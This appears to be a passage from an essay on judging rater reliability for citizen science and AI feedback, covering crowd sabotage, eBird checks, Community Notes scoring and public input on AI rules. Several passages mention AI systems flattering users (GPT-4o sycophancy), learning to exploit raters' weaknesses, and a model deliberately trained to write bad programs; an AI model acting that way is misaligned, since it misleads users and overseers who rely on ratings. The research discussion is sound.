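Unlike galaxies, people can adapt to the volunteers judging them, and some volunteer projects have had to deal with people who submit false work. In 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $50,000 for reassembling shredded documents, which came to about 10,000 pieces according to UC San Diego. A team from the university let anyone move pieces on a shared online board. Its crowd solved the first three of five puzzles in four days. On the third puzzle, people repaired 94% of accidental damage within an hour.

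Members of a rival team then began undoing the crowd's work. In less than an hour, one attacker made 416 moves that destroyed most of what 342 people had built in 39,299 moves. Manuel Cebrian, who led the San Diego team, told Federal News Network at the time that at least three or four people were involved. In the logs, the attacks later appeared to come from two people using eight accounts.

The team restored the board from backups, blocked the attackers' accounts and planned a new board for invited top performers. But activity fell sharply, no new volunteers joined, and the team finished sixth. Saboteurs could do so much damage because everyone shared one board. In Galaxy Zoo, a false vote adds to the other votes on an image but can't erase them. Ratings of AI answers are similarly protected if each person judges separately, nobody can open many accounts, and no single rater supplies a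 large share of the data.

Streby and colleagues showed with invented eBird sightings that false records are harder to catch when they look ordinary. Nobody seemed to notice the fake accounts, and of the 93 unusual sightings whose outcomes the team could report, eBird accepted 27 without asking a question. Alexander Lin-Moore replied in a comment on the paper that the system had excluded most of the records that triggered its checks, as its designers intended. Both points are fair, because the filters catch odd-looking records and let plausible ones through. Training an AI on ratings can likewise remove the oddities that raters notice and leave the plausible errors.

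AI is also weakening the evidence that eBird requests for rare birds. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports that volunteer projects already receive AI-generated and heavily edited images. Many contributors may only want to sharpen their pictures. In one example that eBird reproduces, researchers asked an AI tool to improve a photograph of an Epaulet Oriole, a South American bird. The result looked almost exactly like a Red-winged Blackbird, a North American species.

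eBird now labels over-edited photographs and removes artificial ones from public view. It can also hide all the records of someone who falsifies data, under its community guidelines. It admits that curators may find some alterations very hard to detect, and tells contributors that a blurry original is better than an enhanced copy. Raters of AI work could follow the same principle by checking the original sources and program logs instead of relying on the AI's summary of them.

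### Keeping the tests up to date

Developers can renew their gold items whenever the AI changes. Experts would take a random sample of the latest model's answers, identify the wrong ones, and mix the checked answers into the raters' ordinary work. Real mistakes are better than planted ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines an AI's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on mistakes that arose when Wen and colleagues trained a model themselves.

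Renewal takes a lot of expert time. A developer could reliably detect a 20-point fall in the share of mistakes that raters catch by using 100 known mistakes from each version, each judged once. If 5% of answers are wrong, experts would have to check about 2,000 answers per version to find 100 mistakes. They might also miss the same mistakes as the raters, so they need more time and better evidence.

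A developer can also hold some ratings back from training to check whether the AI has adapted to the quirks of one reward model or one group of raters. But new raters may share the old ones' weaknesses. The readers in Wen's experiment supplied none of the training data, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the AI was trained. Held-back ratings are therefore most useful when they come from people who know more or can investigate further.

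If a developer uses these ratings to choose among 27 versions, the winner's score will again be partly luck, and the developer will need new ratings to measure how good that version is. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Checks against later outcomes, such as Foldit's laboratory tests, depend least on how good the work looks to its judges. An AI developer could check whether a program still works after months of use. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Such satisfaction is still a form of approval, but someone who has lost money after following flattering advice about a business plan may rate that advice differently.

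The drawback is that the results come late. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a six-month check would finish after the company had replaced the version being tested. The results could still show what the raters had missed, in time to change the rewards for the next version.

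## What if there is no right answer to test people against?

Developers can write gold items only for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a program works. On questions of taste, offence or fairness, a skill score can't distinguish people with unusual values from people who make mistakes.

### How weighting silences a minority

Suppose 100 people compare blunt and gentle answers to personal questions. Eighty always prefer the blunt answer, and 20 always prefer the gentle one. The developer gives more weight to people whose choices have more support, then recalculates the support with the new weights. Safron and colleagues used this method for Planet Hunters.

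| Round | Weight of a majority rater | Weight of a minority rater | Minority's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| First | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.9% |
| Second | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| Third | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.4% |

After three rounds the 20 people have almost no influence, although they were as consistent as the other 80. If the majority's choices served as gold items, the Space Warps rule would even count each of the 20 people's votes for a gentle answer as evidence for the blunt one, because it reverses the votes of people who are reliably wrong.

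Real groups rarely disagree about everything, and a minority keeps more weight if it sides with the majority on other questions. But giving everyone an equal vote doesn't solve the problem either. If 80% of people prefer blunt answers and 20% don't, a reward model trained on their votes will score blunt answers about 1.4 points higher, and training will then push the AI towards bluntness with everyone.

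A developer can catch some careless raters without an answer key by asking them the same question twice. But consistent answers don't show whether raters disagree because of their values, since people can also be consistently mistaken.

### Who volunteers and who rates AI

Allf, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Citizen Science as an Ecosystem of Engagement*, surveyed mostly American volunteers from the Christmas Bird Count, Candid Critters (a wildlife camera project in North Carolina) and SciStarter (a website that lists volunteer projects).

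| | Christmas Bird Count | Candid Critters | SciStarter | US population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and not Latino | 96% | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 49% | 43% | 53% | 12% |
| Work in science or a related field | 46% | 33% | 48% | 6% |
| Aged 65 or over | 48% | 30% | 18% | 16% |

Only the bird count survey asked about politics and income. In that survey, 68% of respondents called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of Americans. Their median household income was slightly above the national figure. Only about one in ten people answered the bird count and SciStarter surveys, so the results may over-represent the most enthusiastic volunteers.

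The gender balance depends on the project. According to *Quantifying online citizen science*, 68% of Galaxy Zoo's participants are male, compared with 51% of eBird's. Zooniverse's volunteers are also spread very unevenly across countries.

Recruitment explains some of the skew. In *The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation*, volunteers who joined through their employers were closer to the US average. About 60% were non-Hispanic white and 28% had an advanced degree, though 62% worked in science or technology.

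Less is known about the people who rate AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed what developers have published about them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, 68% were white, and more than 70% had a degree. Neither company has published comparable details for its later models.

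OpenAI also chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. This would tend to exclude people with different values before the rating began. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences and those of a specific group of people, not human values in general.

An unrepresentative pool of volunteers probably does little harm in classifying galaxies, because images with known answers or mirrored images can reveal errors that one group tends to make. But when raters judge what is rude or fair, replacing them with people from another country or generation could change the result without making it more or less accurate.

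### How much the choice of raters matters

The best evidence on this comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Each person described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with AI models, of which two were supposed to be about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

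Participants broadly agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, with importance ratings that averaged 54 and varied widely.

The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the researchers counted only participants in the United States, while one of Mistral's models rose seven places among participants in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic, with some models doing well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones. Different groups sometimes asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, but such groups still differed over which answers they preferred.

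Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population on average than representative groups of 100, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them. But their choices were worse for people who were not white.

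No model satisfied most people. In the US sample, even the most popular one would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. The sample also included only English speakers and still over-represented white, Western and educated people.

### Scoring agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, looks for judgments that people with different views share. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring method, which models each rating as

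constant + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Software estimates all these terms from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. In practice, left-leaning raters tend to have negative viewpoint scores and right-leaning raters positive ones. A note appears publicly if its quality score is at least 0.40.

In this invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. The constant is 0.30, and nobody is especially lenient or strict.

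| | Helpful, camp of 80 | Helpful, camp of 20 | Helpful, everyone | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 15% | 79% | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.95 for the larger camp and 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 for the smaller one. Note A would win a simple vote, but the formula attributes much of its support to viewpoint, so only note B appears. The calculation doesn't include the size of each camp, so a minority of 20% can block a note it finds one-sided.

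The real software has to estimate the viewpoints and quality scores together. It penalises large quality scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so a note's quality score reflects only the support that viewpoint can't easily explain.

This protects a minority only if its disagreement follows the dividing line the software has found. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that the official version still gives each rater a single viewpoint number. If raters on the left and right both like a note that misrepresents a small religious group, that group's objections may hardly affect the score.

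### Pressure to agree

The original method also removed raters whose judgments matched the provisional outcomes less than 66% of the time. This rule and others about the quality of raters' own notes excluded roughly half of all raters. In September 2022 the platform also began requiring people to show that their ratings agreed with eventual outcomes before they could write notes.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings before and after that change. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the viewpoint scores of its remaining members moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

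The researchers think people in the minority began voting for the outcome they expected. The figures would also fit people learning to judge notes more fairly, and the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time. But the minority also rated relatively fewer notes on controversial subjects, which is harder to explain as better judgment.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by consistency instead of agreement. Their software predicts each rating from the formula, including the rater's viewpoint, and gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions. In the example of blunt and gentle answers, both groups would be equally predictable and keep equal weight. The method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, and the average error by about 6%. But someone who calls every note helpful is also very predictable,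 so a developer would still need another way to catch raters who make no effort.

### What the notes achieve

In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note the formula had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a separate randomised test on the platform, notes made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or share a post.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They compared each post that received a public note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by 46.1% after the note appeared, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the median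 time to a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes and found that only 10.0% were ever public, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note was public, people who usually agreed with its writer supported it more, while people who usually disagreed voted against it more. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of health notes never collected enough votes for a verdict.

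The results also vary by language. Only 5.83% of Polish notes received a "helpful" verdict, according to *Community Notes* (2025), and languages with fewer notes generally had lower rates. Small communities may have too few raters to show agreement between camps.

### When AI writes the notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. They also suggested training the AI on the results. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft, calculate the quality score those ratings would produce, and reward the AI for a high score. An AI trained this way would gain little from writing notes that please only one side.

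X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked in June 2026. The largest AI writer, which Miller and Baxter's team runs, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly, but used only 22% of people's ratings. It saves raters' time by predicting which posts will earn a public note and by deleting unpromising notes after as few as three ratings. People still matter as writers, because 30% of the posts with a public note had no AI-proposed note.

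An independent field test had more mixed results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had their own AI write 1,614 notes and compared them with people's notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher with neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 higher with right-leaning ones. 13% of the AI's notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of people's, partly because the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it.

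These figures measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues warned in their 2025 proposal that an AI might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. The largest writer now includes a model its developers trained on what raters found helpful, so it could adapt to the raters' weaknesses.

### Letting the public write the rules

A developer can also ask people for general principles instead of ratings of individual answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports. Polis scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, so notes A and B in the example above would score about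 0.14 and 0.56.

Anthropic turned the results into a constitution, the written principles that its Constitutional AI method relies on. About half of it overlapped with the constitution the company had written itself. The model trained on the public version did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as the one trained on the company's version, and it showed less social bias. *Decoding Alignment* suggests that this work probably led Anthropic to add a principle about disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3.

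This approach gives the public a say without millions of ratings, but the organisers still make many choices. Anthropic's staff, for example, merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Principles can also hide disagreement, since people who all support "be fair" may disagree about whether a particular answer is fair.

People can find common ground even in severe conflicts. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the Community Notes formula to votes by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to find statements that both sides accepted. But peacebuilders are probably more willing to agree than most people. A project can also leave out statements that people don't agree on, whereas an AI has to respond somehow to every question it receives, and even refusing favours some people's values over others'.

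### Should public approval decide?

One view is that the raters should represent the public, because the public has to live with the results. Kirk and colleagues describe participation as a matter of justice. They also have a practical reason, because in their simulation groups drawn from one part of the population often chose badly for the rest. On this view, a developer that relies on a few dozen contractors imposes a small group's preferences on everyone, however carefully the contractors work.

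The opposing view is that approval is the wrong test for safety questions with factual answers. Even a perfectly representative crowd can be wrong about whether a dose of medicine is lethal. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people may want things that harm them or others, such as an AI that seems more human than it is.

Community Notes offers some evidence that approval can be a guide to accuracy. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate. But so few health notes get a verdict that the system may have high purity and low completeness. That may be acceptable for public notes, where a false correction could damage trust in the whole system. The same system would be a poor way to catch dangerous AI answers, because one camp could block a true warning by rejecting it.

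The two views conflict less if developers separate questions of fact from questions of value. Chemists can judge whether an answer would help someone make a poison, and developers can use gold items to test whether raters recognise such answers. But chemists have no special authority over how much useful chemistry an AI should withhold to reduce that risk, which depends partly on values. For that question, a developer could recruit a representative group, explain the known risks to them, and publish how they split before merging their votes.

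Some disputes will be hard to classify as being about facts or values, because people often disagree about facts along political lines. A developer could show raters the evidence and ask again. If the disagreement shrinks, it was probably at least partly about facts. If it doesn't, the raters may hold different values or distrust the evidence, so the developer would still need to ask them why.
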